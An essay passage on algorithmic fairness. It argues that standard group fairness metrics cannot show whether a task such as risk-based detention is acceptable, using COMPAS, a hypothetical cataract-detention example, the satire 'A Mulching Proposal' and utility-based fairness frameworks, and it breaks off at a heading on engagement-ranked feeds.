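Supporters of the death penalty object that every punishment is arbitrary to some degree, so the argument would also require abolishing prisons. Nathanson replies that death is far more severe than any other punishment and does not seem necessary for public safety. Stichter adds that a state can release and compensate a wrongly convicted prisoner but can do neither for someone it has executed. He notes, however, that this difference matters only when the person did not deserve to die. If the only complaint is that other murderers received lighter sentences, there is no mistaken execution to undo.

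Van den Haag does not think that mistaken executions settle the matter either. He cites a survey that counted 35 innocent people among 7,000 executed between 1900 and 1985, and although he doubts the data, he accepts that a few innocent people will die. Trucking and construction also kill bystanders, he says, and we continue them for their benefits. Stichter answers that a road death may be just as tragic without being an injustice, and that anyone who accepts the risk of executing the innocent has to name a benefit that life imprisonment could not provide. Neither argument depends on whether the mistakes fall equally on different races.

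### COMPAS without the racial disparity

Narayanan asked whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Suppose that Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate and that COMPAS has the same error rates for both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Suppose also that its flags are right 60% of the time, which is close to what ProPublica found. If a judge detained 1,000 flagged defendants before trial, about 400 would have gone two years without another arrest if released. The other 600 would be in jail for crimes they had not yet committed, and no court would yet have convicted any of the 1,000 of the original charge.

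Narayanan separates objections about how defendants fare relative to each other from objections about what the state owes any defendant, and credits Hellman with explaining the difference. Racial objections of the first kind don't apply to the imaginary COMPAS, but objections of the second kind remain. Narayanan also mentions objections to the system as a whole, for example that it burdens communities where many people are already in prison.

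Critics of risk-based detention call it "precrime" because it jails people for what they might do. They argue that it fails to respect people as responsible agents, because a defendant who is likely to reoffend can still decide not to. On this view, the state should wait for that decision before taking her freedom away. Critics also argue that precrime changes the purpose of criminal justice from rehabilitating people to confining them, and they worry that defendants cannot effectively challenge a score they do not understand. Van den Haag's principle also poses a problem for precrime, because a forecast cannot establish guilt if guilt is personal and depends on what someone did.

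Defenders of preventive detention reply that it is not punishment, so nobody has to deserve it. The US Supreme Court took this position in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld a federal law that lets judges hold dangerous defendants before trial. Governments also quarantine people with infectious diseases without treating them as guilty of anything. Releasing a dangerous defendant can also harm people who are as innocent as any detainee, such as a witness he attacks. But the law in *Salerno* required much more than a risk score. Prosecutors had to show at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep the public safe.

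The two sides differ most over the comparison with quarantine. A defendant can choose to obey the law, but someone with a contagious disease cannot choose not to be contagious. A defender of pretrial detention can answer that some people will predictably choose badly and that the public should not have to bear the risk. But if the state takes an innocent person's freedom as a precaution for the benefit of others, it seems to owe her decent conditions, compensation, and release as soon as the danger has passed. A jail that treats her like a convict and pays her nothing does not meet that standard. A forecast of rearrest within two years also does not establish that she is dangerous in the few months before her trial.

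The case for detaining a defendant who has credibly threatened to kill a witness is reasonable, and much stronger than the case for detaining someone because 60% of people with similar questionnaire answers were later arrested for something. Both depend on how serious and how probable the harm is, and on what the state may do to prevent it. The absence of a racial disparity removes one objection to detention, but it is not a reason to detain anyone.

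A defendant could also make a comparative complaint that has nothing to do with race. Suppose she and her neighbour are equally likely to commit a crime next year, but only she is awaiting trial. If the risk alone justifies jailing her, it also justifies jailing him, which few people would accept. A defender of detention can reply that the charge gives the state some authority over her that it lacks over him. That may be right, but then the forecast is only part of the justification. COMPAS scores defendants, so the neighbour would never appear in the data auditors use to compare groups.

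### Demeaning treatment and sorting by ethnicity

Some wrongs are hard to classify as either comparative or non-comparative. Narayanan thinks that automated video interviews harm job applicants even when the results show no disparity, because it is demeaning to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. That complaint is non-comparative. But he also notes that employers mostly use these interviews for jobs such as retail and call centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. This makes the complaint comparative as well, since it is also about how employers treat applicants for low-paid jobs. An audit of one interview tool would miss this difference in treatment because everyone in its data had to take the interview.

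Demeaning someone is partly comparative, because it means treating them as lower in status than others. The legal scholar Paul Brest imagined a school principal who tells Black students to sit on the left of an auditorium and white students on the right because he likes how it looks. The seats are equally good, but Hellman argued in an earlier book that the order demeans the Black students. The reason is hard to explain without mentioning segregation, which concerns how one group treated another. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes race and gender as organising principles of many societies, which have limited people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing. Seating students by surname has no such history. The wrong in the auditorium is therefore comparative, but comparing the two groups' seats would not reveal it.

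Denying people basic goods also combines the two kinds of wrong, but in a different way. *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination* (2020) discusses the philosopher Sophia Moreau's view that people who lack certain goods cannot be equals in society, or see themselves as equals. The essay applies this view to Alyne, who died without timely maternity care. On Hellman's account, one could tell that Alyne was wronged just by checking whether she got the care she needed, even though the denial counts as discrimination because of its connection to equality. A hospital system that turned away the same share of women from every ethnic group would still leave the women it turned away without care.

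Suppose the police want cameras that pick out members of a persecuted minority so that officers can detain them. Detaining innocent people wrongs each of them, however others are treated, and choosing them by ethnicity also marks them as inferior. If the police detained everybody, they would no longer single out the minority, but they would wrong many more people.

A group fairness metric can detect part of this. A perfectly accurate system would flag 100% of the minority and nobody else, which is the largest possible violation of demographic parity. But a clinic would get the same result if it used ancestry to decide whom to offer a genetic test, and few people would object to that. An auditor could not calculate equalised odds by ethnicity. Everyone in the minority has the "trait" that the system looks for and nobody else does, so the minority has no false positive rate and everyone else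 has no true positive rate. The auditor could still compare men with women, and the police system might well pass.

It is less clear whether sorting people by ethnicity is wrong in itself. In *Fullilove v. Klutznick* (1980), a case about reserving public contracts for minority-owned businesses, Justice John Paul Stevens objected to the very attempt to define racial groups precisely. He wrote that a government that wanted objective criteria would have to study precedents such as the Nazi regulation of 1935, which defined who was Jewish by parentage, marriage and membership of a religious community. Simons, who quotes the passage, reads it as a worry about the unequal effects of such programmes. Hellman sees nothing obviously wrong with intending to classify people by race, and the clinic example supports her view. If she is right, the police system is wrong because of the detention and the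 contempt for the minority, and a government that used the same classifications to direct help to people would need a separate assessment.

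## The argument that passing a fairness test cannot show a task is acceptable

A clinic and a police force can sort the same people by ethnicity equally accurately, and an auditor who compares the groups will get the same figures for both. This suggests a general argument:

1. A standard group fairness metric depends only on each person's group, outcome and prediction.
2. Two systems can match in all of these respects even though one has an acceptable task and the other does not.
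3. So no such metric can settle whether a task is acceptable.

This wording is a reconstruction of a point that critics of the metrics have made in other ways, including satire. A metric is a calculation, so if an acceptable task and an unacceptable one supply the same inputs, either both pass or both fail. The textbook chapter *Classification* supports the claim about inputs, noting that criteria of this kind take no account of what the decision maker intends or how the decisions affect people.

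Hardt and colleagues used similar reasoning to show the limits of equalised odds, the criterion they were proposing. One lender might score applicants on their past financial activity, then add or subtract points for their group. Another might score them on wealth alone, which predicts repayment directly but differs between groups. The first method looks like profiling, and the second does not. But the numbers can be chosen so that an applicant with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) at either lender, whatever their group, and each group's scores have the same distribution at both. Together with the sizes of the groups, these probabilities and distributions determine every statistic that an oblivious test can use, so every such test gives the same result for both lenders. According to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), criteria that also use the applicants'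 other features cannot distinguish the lenders either.

Hardt and colleagues compared cases that had the same statistics but differed in how the score came about. In the argument about tasks, the cases also share the same statistics, but they differ in what happens to the people flagged.

### One eye test, two tasks

Suppose a program examines photographs of people's eyes and flags those who seem to have cataracts. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, 200 of whom have cataracts. In each group, the program flags 160 of the people with cataracts and 80 of those without. In one country, the health service offers everyone flagged a free operation if a surgeon confirms they need it. In another, the government detains everyone flagged because it does not want people with failing sight on the streets.

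| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with cataracts | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 160 |
| False flags | 80 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 67% |
| Operations, if flags lead to treatment | 160 | 160 |
| Detainees, if flags lead to detention | 240 | 240 |

Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all hold, because the two columns are identical. In one country, the health service treats 320 people and gives 160 others an unnecessary appointment, while in the other, the government locks up 480 people who have done nothing wrong. A reader could not tell from the percentages which country they came from.

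Better predictions would not make the detention acceptable, because a program that made no mistakes would still detain 400 people, all of them with cataracts. The 40 people whom the program misses in each group go without an operation in one country but escape detention in the other.

The example would also work with other counts, including unequal ones. If the program missed more cataracts in group B, it would fail equalised odds in both countries. That would be a reason for the health service to improve the program, but not to stop offering operations. So neither passing nor failing a fairness test settles whether a task is acceptable.

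People who feared detention would probably avoid having their eyes photographed, which would soon change the statistics, but parity would remain if both groups avoided it equally. The example also works if every wrong is comparative, because one can still object that the government treats people with cataracts worse than everyone else, which is not a comparison between groups A and B.

### How easily a bad task can pass

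The detention programme could also pass by flagging all 2,000 people. The flag rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so demographic parity and equalised odds would hold. Both groups have a base rate of 20%, so 20% of flags would be correct in each. Predictive parity would therefore hold too, though it would fail if the base rates differed. Parity only requires equal rates across groups, and the rates are equal whether the government detains 1% of each group or all of it.

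An auditor would notice a flag rate of 100%, but that rate alone does not show that the task is bad. A vaccination programme, for example, may be right to include everyone.

A developer can also pass by adjusting an existing score. Hardt and colleagues describe a method that satisfies equalised odds by setting a different threshold for each group and, where necessary, deciding some cases at random. The developer needs data on people's groups, scores and outcomes, but does not have to retrain the model. The method usually reduces accuracy, because the adjusted system can do no better for any group than the original score does for the group it predicts worst. It works the same way whatever the score is used for, so a police force could use it as easily as a hospital.

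For a pass to be even weak evidence that a task is acceptable, acceptable tasks must pass more often than unacceptable ones. Perhaps they do, since careful organisations may both choose better tasks and test their systems more thoroughly. But once organisations want the pass for its own sake, those with bad tasks can adjust their systems to get it too, which makes a pass less informative. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to the problem that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They worry that a system can meet a fairness target and still distribute benefits and harms unfairly. A pass is even weaker evidence about whether the system should exist.

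### *A Mulching Proposal*

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made the case through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*, which is written as a research paper and echoes the title of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. Its fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, wants to solve food shortages and population ageing by turning old people into slurry. The company started by making volunteers into substitutes for hash browns, bananas and butter, and paid their families. When too few people volunteered, it built an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections. A computer vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones carry them to a processing centre.

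Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks the researchers for help. They apply a framework called fairness, accountability and transparency. To check fairness, they test the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have consented through employment contracts. The researchers divide these people into thirty groups by race and gender. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) and 0.7% of the group it selects least. The company's engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. After that, the rates range from 41.2% to 56.9%. The table gives five of the thirty groups.

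| Share selected for mulching | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |

The rate for white cisgender men has not changed, and the rates for the other 29 groups have all risen, which has raised the average across the thirty groups from 9% to 50%. The researchers are pleased that the results are much fairer, but this is levelling down, since most people are in much more danger and nobody is safer. The company could also have achieved demographic parity by closing, which would have reduced every group's rate to 0%.

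The researchers set out to compare false positives and false negatives, but they report only selection rates, so they come close to demographic parity rather than equalised odds. But the lowest rate is 72% of the highest, which falls short of the 80% rule. The company could meet that rule by killing more people in the five groups with the lowest rates, four of which are white.

The researchers are just as thorough about accountability and transparency. The drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and anyone who does can speak to a human operator. Relatives receive the serial numbers of the relevant food products and have 30 days to appeal. If the company made a mistake, it will supply another elderly person at a discount. The drone also lists the variables behind its decision, such as how many birthday cards the person received from relatives.

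Keyes and colleagues give their own diagnosis through imaginary critics. These critics would say that the researchers treated every moral problem as a fault in the data or the deployment, and so ignored whether killing old people is wrong in principle. They would say the problem is that the company is "making people into sausage", not how it does so. They would also say that the researchers reduced ethics to checkboxes and lent the company scientific approval when they should have opposed it. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about large language models, describes the original as a parody of attempts to add ethics to problematic technology.

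Adding a comparison by age, which a competent auditor might say the fictional researchers forgot, would not show whether the task is acceptable. An algorithm that selects only people over 60 fails demographic parity by age, but so does a free bus pass for people over 60. The company could also pass the age test by mulching lonely people of all ages.

If the company had selected only volunteers, many people would still find the task horrifying, but some would think consent made a difference. Selection rates do not record whether anyone consented.

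### Whether anyone claims that passing is enough

Auditors could reply that the satire attacks a claim they have never made. Some researchers do say that their methods are insufficient. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) concludes that these methods are not a panacea but can be valuable as part of a broader solution. *Fair Enough* (2021), which tries to reduce a list of dozens of metrics to the most informative ones, accepts that an algorithm could satisfy all of them and still perpetuate social inequities. Its examples are milder than mulching, however, and concern access to the model rather than the model's task. A fair model might be too expensive for most organisations or too difficult for most programmers to use.

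Companies can be less cautious about what an audit proves. HireVue sells software for video interviews and has used AI to assess them. In 2019 the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the Federal Trade Commission that this was an unfair and deceptive trade practice, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). HireVue denied doing anything illegal, but it stopped using candidates' facial expressions. It also hired an auditing firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which interviewed HireVue's experts and reviewed its documents. ORCAA (2021) found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

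That finding does not show whether employers should use software to judge interviews. But HireVue (2021) announced it in a press release with a headline about the company's commitment to "transparent and ethical use of AI in hiring". The company did not say outright that unbiased software must be ethical, though a reader could easily infer this. The Markup discusses the case in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) and asks whether audits like this one reduce bias or are "simply good PR".

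The auditors' reply is a fair defense of careful researchers and of ORCAA, which limited its statement to fairness and bias. But the auditors are disputing only the satire's choice of target, because anyone who says that passing is obviously not enough has accepted the argument's conclusion.

### Judging the task to choose a metric

A better objection is that auditors have to think about the task before they can run a fairness test. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes metrics as choices that carry assumptions about which errors matter and to whom. In an example based on COMPAS, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair to them if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. An auditor therefore needs to know what a high score leads to before deciding which gaps to worry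 about.

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built this step into *Aequitas*, a free auditing toolkit. People who tried an early version complained that it offered too many metrics and no help in choosing between them, so the developers added a "Fairness Tree". Its questions include whether the system's predictions will lead to interventions, and whether those will help or hurt people. The auditor should concentrate on false positives if the interventions will hurt people, and on false negatives if they will help.

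One of their examples is a project in a large American city, which wanted to offer support to the 150 people most likely to have further contact with the criminal justice system. The developers' analysis focused on about 400,000 people who had already had repeated contact with it. Since unneeded support would do no harm, they compared the share of people in each group who got into trouble again after the model left them out. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, so the model more often overlooked African Americans who needed support. If the city had wanted to arrest 150 people, following the tree would have meant looking at the people selected by mistake instead.

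Choosing a metric in this way requires a judgement about whether the task helps or hurts people, but not about whether it is justified. Saleiro and colleagues say the tree assumes the decision maker has already settled the fundamental policy options. Someone auditing the detention of people with cataracts would answer that the intervention hurts people. The tree would then direct them to false positives, where they would find a rate of 10% in both groups and no disparity. Logan-Nolan's auditors could follow the same steps.

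Equal opportunity, the weaker version of equalised odds, similarly requires someone to decide which outcome counts as favourable before calculating anything, because the data do not show this. The objection therefore shows that an audit as a whole can contain moral judgements that a metric does not. But the auditor makes those judgements before running the test, and the result does not confirm them or correct a mistaken assumption that the task is justified.

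### Fairness in the ordinary sense

Some philosophers would object to the word "fairness" in the name of the metrics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithmic fairness is just ordinary fairness in situations that involve algorithms. Its survey includes complaints that do not compare groups, for example that a system is inaccurate, that nobody can explain its decisions, or that a human should have made them. On this view, detaining people for having cataracts could be unfair even if every metric showed parity, and someone could reject the system for that reason.

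This is a good reason not to say that fairness is irrelevant to whether a task is acceptable. But the argument is about metrics, and the broader the meaning of fairness, the less of it a metric can measure. Anyone assessing a system for every complaint in the encyclopedia would have to ask what the system is for and what its operators owe people. Even that assessment might miss some bad tasks. Suppose poachers use a model to predict where the last members of a rhinoceros species will go to drink. The task is wrong, but it would be odd to call unfairness the main problem.

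Philosophers who think that parity matters also disagree about how it relates to fairness. According to the encyclopedia, Hedden treats calibration within groups as necessary for fairness, while Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives only as a sign that something may be unfair. Neither position implies that passing a fairness test is enough to show that a task is acceptable.

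Weerts and colleagues argue that demographic parity assumes each group is, on average, equally deserving of the prediction, while equalised odds assumes this only among people with the same outcome. These assumptions may well be true of the groups in the eye test, because none of their members deserves to be in detention. Each group therefore deserves a detention rate of zero, but a metric that only requires equal rates is satisfied when every group's rate is 24%.

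### How far the argument goes

The argument holds against these objections if its conclusion is precise. A system can pass a metric that uses only group, outcome and prediction whether or not its task is acceptable. To judge the task, someone also needs to know what the system is for, what happens to the people it flags, and whether the institution has any right to do that to them. Parity still matters, because a health service that found cataracts in group A and routinely missed them in group B would be treating group B badly, even though free operations are a good idea.

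The argument also does not show that a task is wrong. It relies on the judgement that detaining people for having cataracts is unacceptable, which most people will accept without needing a reason. Real tasks are rarely so clear. Someone who objects to scoring job interviews, for example, has to explain what is wrong with it, and pointing out that a bias audit left the question open is not enough.

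The argument also applies only to standard metrics. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) proposes metrics that account for how much a decision benefits or harms each person. Such a metric could distinguish an operation from detention because it includes information that the eight counts leave out.

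## Fairness measures that count benefits and harms

Counting benefits and harms is the strongest reply to the argument that metrics cannot be used to judge whether a task is ethical. Baumann and colleagues propose a framework for doing this that requires four choices.

The first choice is how to measure utility, meaning how good or bad a result is for the person affected. Let d be 1 if the system flags someone and 0 if it does not, and let y be 1 if that person has the trait and 0 if not. In the simplest version, someone has to supply a utility u(d,y) for each combination, which means choosing the four numbers u(1,1), u(1,0), u(0,1) and u(0,0). If a flag means getting a loan and the trait is being able to repay, u(1,0) is the value of a loan to someone who cannot repay it. Each group's score is the average utility of its members.

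Next, someone chooses which groups to compare, usually by race or gender, and decides whether something such as need or merit entitles some people to more than others. The framework calls such a basis a claim differentiator. If it is ability to repay, the metric compares men who would repay with women who would repay. Without a claim differentiator, the metric compares all men with all women.

The last choice is a pattern of justice, which determines what counts as a just distribution:

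- **Equality** requires the same average utility in every group.
- **Maximin**, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, selects the decision rule that gives the worst-off group the highest average.
- **Priority** selects the rule with the highest total after multiplying the worst-off group's average by some number k greater than 1.
- **Sufficiency** requires every group's average to reach a threshold, and permits any inequality above it.

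### Standard metrics as special cases

Suppose being flagged is worth 1 and not being flagged is worth 0, whether or not the person has the trait. A group's average utility is then its flag rate, so the equality pattern requires equal flag rates across groups, which is demographic parity. Other choices produce the other standard criteria, always with equality as the pattern.

| Criterion | What affects utility | Whom it compares across groups |
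|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Being flagged | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | Being flagged | People with the trait |
| Equalised odds | Being flagged | People with the same outcome |
| Predictive parity | Having the trait | People who were flagged |

Counting benefits and harms exposes assumptions that people may not know they are making. A bank that adopts equal opportunity for loans assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, that people who would default have no claim worth considering, and that equality between men and women is desirable even if it leaves both worse off.

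Baumann and colleagues use an imaginary cancer drug to show how such assumptions can go wrong. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a year of healthy life. The drug cures the cancer, but a patient who gets side effects loses 0.8 of a year, so treatment is worthwhile only for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding them. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding them would lose 0.56 of a year on average with the drug, compared with 0.4 without it. If side effects are more common in a minority group, the hospital will treat fewer of its members. Demographic parity would push the hospital to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, or to refuse majority patients whom it would probably help.

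The framework also explains why the standard criteria cannot distinguish an operation from a detention. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a nonzero constant, does not change the result of an equality test. If everyone loses 100 points, the gap between the groups stays the same. Multiplying by −1 turns every benefit into a harm, but groups that were equal remain equal. Putting a value on each outcome is therefore not enough to judge a task if the metric only tests whether groups are equal.

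### When both groups lose

The eye test flagged 160 people with cataracts and 80 without in each group of 1,000. Suppose an operation adds 12.5 points, detention subtracts 12.5 points and an unnecessary appointment changes nothing. Everyone else stays at 0, as they would without the programme. In each group, the health service adds 160 × 12.5 = 2,000 points, an average of +2 per person. The government that detains people subtracts 240 × 12.5 = 3,000 points, an average of −3 per person.

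The table adds two alternatives: no programme, and an uneven health service that finds only 80 of the 200 cataracts in group B. The priority score uses k = 2.

| | Group A | Group B | Equality gap | Worst-off group | Priority score | Both groups at 0 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −9 | No |
| Operations | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +6 | Yes |
| Uneven operations | +2 | +1 | 1 | +1 | +4 | Yes |
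| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Only the uneven health service fails the equality test, although it treats 240 people and harms nobody. Detention gets a perfect score on that test, but maximin and priority both rank it last, and it fails to meet a sufficiency threshold of zero. Unlike parity, these three measures can detect a harm that falls on everyone.

Maximin and priority only compare the options people list, so they can rule out a task only if abandoning it is one of those options. If the government has already decided to detain 240 people in each group, every way of choosing them scores −3, so detention satisfies maximin. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) recommends that data scientists use a procedure that takes a business goal as given and looks for the best decision rule that meets a fairness constraint.

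Sufficiency does not require a list, but someone has to decide which level counts as zero. A government that used to detain 480 people in each group could set zero at that level, and its new programme would then score +3.

Averages can also hide harm. Suppose the other 760 people in each group feel safer because of the detentions, a benefit worth 5 points each. The average rises from −3 to +0.8, which passes the threshold even though 240 people are still in detention. Applying the threshold only to people who were flagged would expose the harm, since their average is −12.5. But a tax inspection also leaves the person inspected worse off, and few people think that makes tax inspections wrong. A negative score shows that a system harms people, but someone still has to decide whether the harm is justified.

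### Levelling down

Philosophers debated equality that benefits nobody long before computer scientists had fairness metrics. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) compares a world where everyone's well-being is at 150 with one where half the people are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would have to prefer the first, although everyone in it is much worse off.

Hardly anyone cares only about equality, so Parfit directs his objection at the more moderate view that inequality is one bad thing among others. On that view, whenever an inequality disappears, the outcome is better in one respect. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be good in one way, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Parfit says that many people find this implication absurd, and he calls the argument the Levelling Down Objection.

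A defender of equality can reply that blinding people would still be terrible overall. Parfit accepts that this reply is consistent, but the objection is that blinding them would not be good in any way. A defender can also hold that inequality is unjust only when someone wrongly produces it, and that people who are worse off have a claim to be made better off but not to have others made worse off. The objection therefore does not refute every belief in equality, but it counts heavily against using the gap between groups as the only measure of a system, because then nothing else can outweigh the supposed improvement.

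Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field has adopted this extreme view without meaning to, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". In their main example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 70% of cases in Black patients and 90% in white patients. The developers can lower the threshold for Black patients until the rate reaches 80%, though this causes more false alarms. If lowering it further would cause too many false alarms, they can still close the gap by reducing the rate for white patients to 80%. With that reduction, the system would miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit from the change.

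Levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity constraint. Changing the least certain predictions satisfies the constraint with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have some of these predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from the Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 toolkits and found that each reached parity partly by raising the figures for one sex and partly by lowering them for the other. The usual reports give only the gap between the groups, so a reader would not know that one group's figures had fallen.

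That does not prove that the losses were unnecessary. If a college has 100 places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men. Cancer predictions are not limited in this way, so catching a case in one patient need not mean missing one in another, unless there are too few scans for everyone who needs one.

Levelling down also happens outside computing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure took pools away from white residents without giving Black residents anything. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a case in which levelling down may have been worthwhile. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, as a step towards issuing them to everyone. The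 suspension was justified by what it might achieve, which a metric does not measure.

They propose replacing parity with minimum rates, for example by requiring a cancer model to detect at least 80% of cases in every group. Reducing one group's rate would then not help meet the standard. Like sufficiency, this standard is absolute, and under it the mulching company could not have called its higher selection rates an improvement.

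It still does not assess the task. For a system that detains people, the natural choice would be to set a minimum for the true negative rate, the share of people without the trait whom the system leaves alone. The eye test leaves alone 720 of the 800 people without cataracts in each group, so it would pass a minimum of 90%. The 160 people it correctly identifies, whom the government then detains, would not affect the result. To judge the detention, a measure has to count the harm from correct flags as well as from mistakes.

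### Weighing jail against crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson count both the benefits and the harms of jailing defendants before trial. American courts allow this when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson apply this standard literally. Because the law forbids punishment before conviction, they also assume that a defendant's suffering counts as much as anyone else's, which means detention must prevent more harm than it causes.

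Economists often compare harms by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but the answers depend on how much money people have. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to imagine suffering each harm themselves. They asked whether people would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary, and how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary.

| Time in jail | Crime that the median respondent considered equally bad |
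|---|---|
| One day | Burglary |
| Three days | Robbery |
| One month | Aggravated assault |

Stevenson and Mayson write in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that nearly a third of the respondents to their survey had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had been. This group's median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, a month's detention has to prevent at least one serious assault on average to prevent as much harm as it causes. The court would have to be nearly certain that the defendant would otherwise commit one. In a 2010 validation study of COMPAS, only 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest, and by the median answer this would cause about 40 times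 as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people whose detention would be justified on these grounds.

This conclusion would be the same if the tool had identical error rates for Black and white defendants. A test that weighs benefits and harms can therefore provide evidence that the task itself is unethical, which a test of parity between groups cannot do.

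The exact ratio is open to dispute. Many violent crimes never lead to an arrest, so 2.5% is probably too low an estimate of offending. But even if the true figure were 10%, a court would have to jail ten people for a month to prevent one offence. Murder is harder to account for because it is very rare but much worse than any of the crimes in the table. The survey's designers acknowledge in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* that people may be bad at imagining jail or assault, and that the method ignores the indirect harm both crime and jail can cause to families and communities.

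Inquest also reports that studies differ on gender. Stevenson and Mayson found little variation by gender, but the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who used the same method to study prison sentences, found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. If Bambauer and Roth are right, jailing equal proportions of men and women would satisfy demographic parity but harm women more.

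### What the utilities leave out

Someone has to decide how much an operation or a month in jail is worth, and Baumann and colleagues accept that this is difficult in practice. A survey can help, but an organisation that wants its system to pass has a reason to choose favourable numbers. The government that detains people with cataracts might say that detention protects them from traffic and is worth +5. An auditor who rejected that figure would be judging detention itself, and the metric would only reflect that judgement.

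Consent causes a similar problem. Suppose two patients have the same successful cataract operation, but one agreed to it and surgeons forced it on the other. Their eyesight improves equally, so a measure of health would not distinguish the two cases. One could subtract points for the use of force, but how many would depend on a prior view of how wrong it is to operate on people against their will.

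Rights fit even less well, because they may forbid an action regardless of the total. Someone who objects to jailing people on the basis of a forecast would consider the ratio of 40 to 1 irrelevant, and would still object if each detention prevented ten assaults. Parfit explicitly considers only cases in which nobody deserves or is already entitled to the benefits. Patterns of justice that suit those cases may not suit a jail, since defendants already have a claim to their freedom. Baumann and colleagues say it is unclear how a formal criterion could represent a theory based on entitlements, such as Robert Nozick's.

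The framework also covers only the people the system makes decisions about. In the pretrial case, that leaves out crime victims, so every detention would look like a pure loss, even that of a man about to kill someone. Stevenson and Mayson avoid this by including victims in the calculation. A social media company would similarly have to choose whether to count only its users' welfare.

### Whether these are still group fairness metrics

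Baumann and colleagues define group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups, so all four patterns count as group fairness under their definition. In the narrower sense used so far, a group fairness metric compares outputs or errors across groups. A sufficiency threshold doesn't fit that sense because it compares each group's average with a minimum. Group A's average of −3 would breach the threshold even if group B did not exist, whereas an equality gap needs two groups. Stevenson and Mayson's test does not use demographic groups at all.

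In the detention example, the utilities and the threshold determine the verdict on the task, and the comparison between groups plays no part. That matters more than the choice of name. Reporting the results by group is still worthwhile, because a programme with a good overall average may harm one group badly. But the whole exercise is a welfare assessment that includes a fairness check, and a company that has only measured parity has not done one.

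In *Formalising Trade-offs Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021) recommend that organisations choose Key Ethics Indicators, measures tailored to a particular decision, and examine the trade-offs between them. A mortgage lender, for example, might track how many people get loans, how many later lose their homes and how often it refuses Black applicants. This avoids combining everything into one total and can include harms that a parity test ignores. However, the indicators are meant to show whether an algorithm fits the decision maker's own values, so the company in the mulching satire could choose the amount of food produced as an indicator and do very well on it.

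## Social media feeds built to maximise engagement

Social media feeds are harder to judge than mulching or detention for cataracts, which almost everyone already agrees are wrong. Billions of people choose to use them and many enjoy them, but critics accuse the companies of making money by keeping people online longer than they want to be. Many feeds order posts by how much engagement (clicks, replies, time spent and other measurable activity) each is likely to produce.

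### How the ranking works

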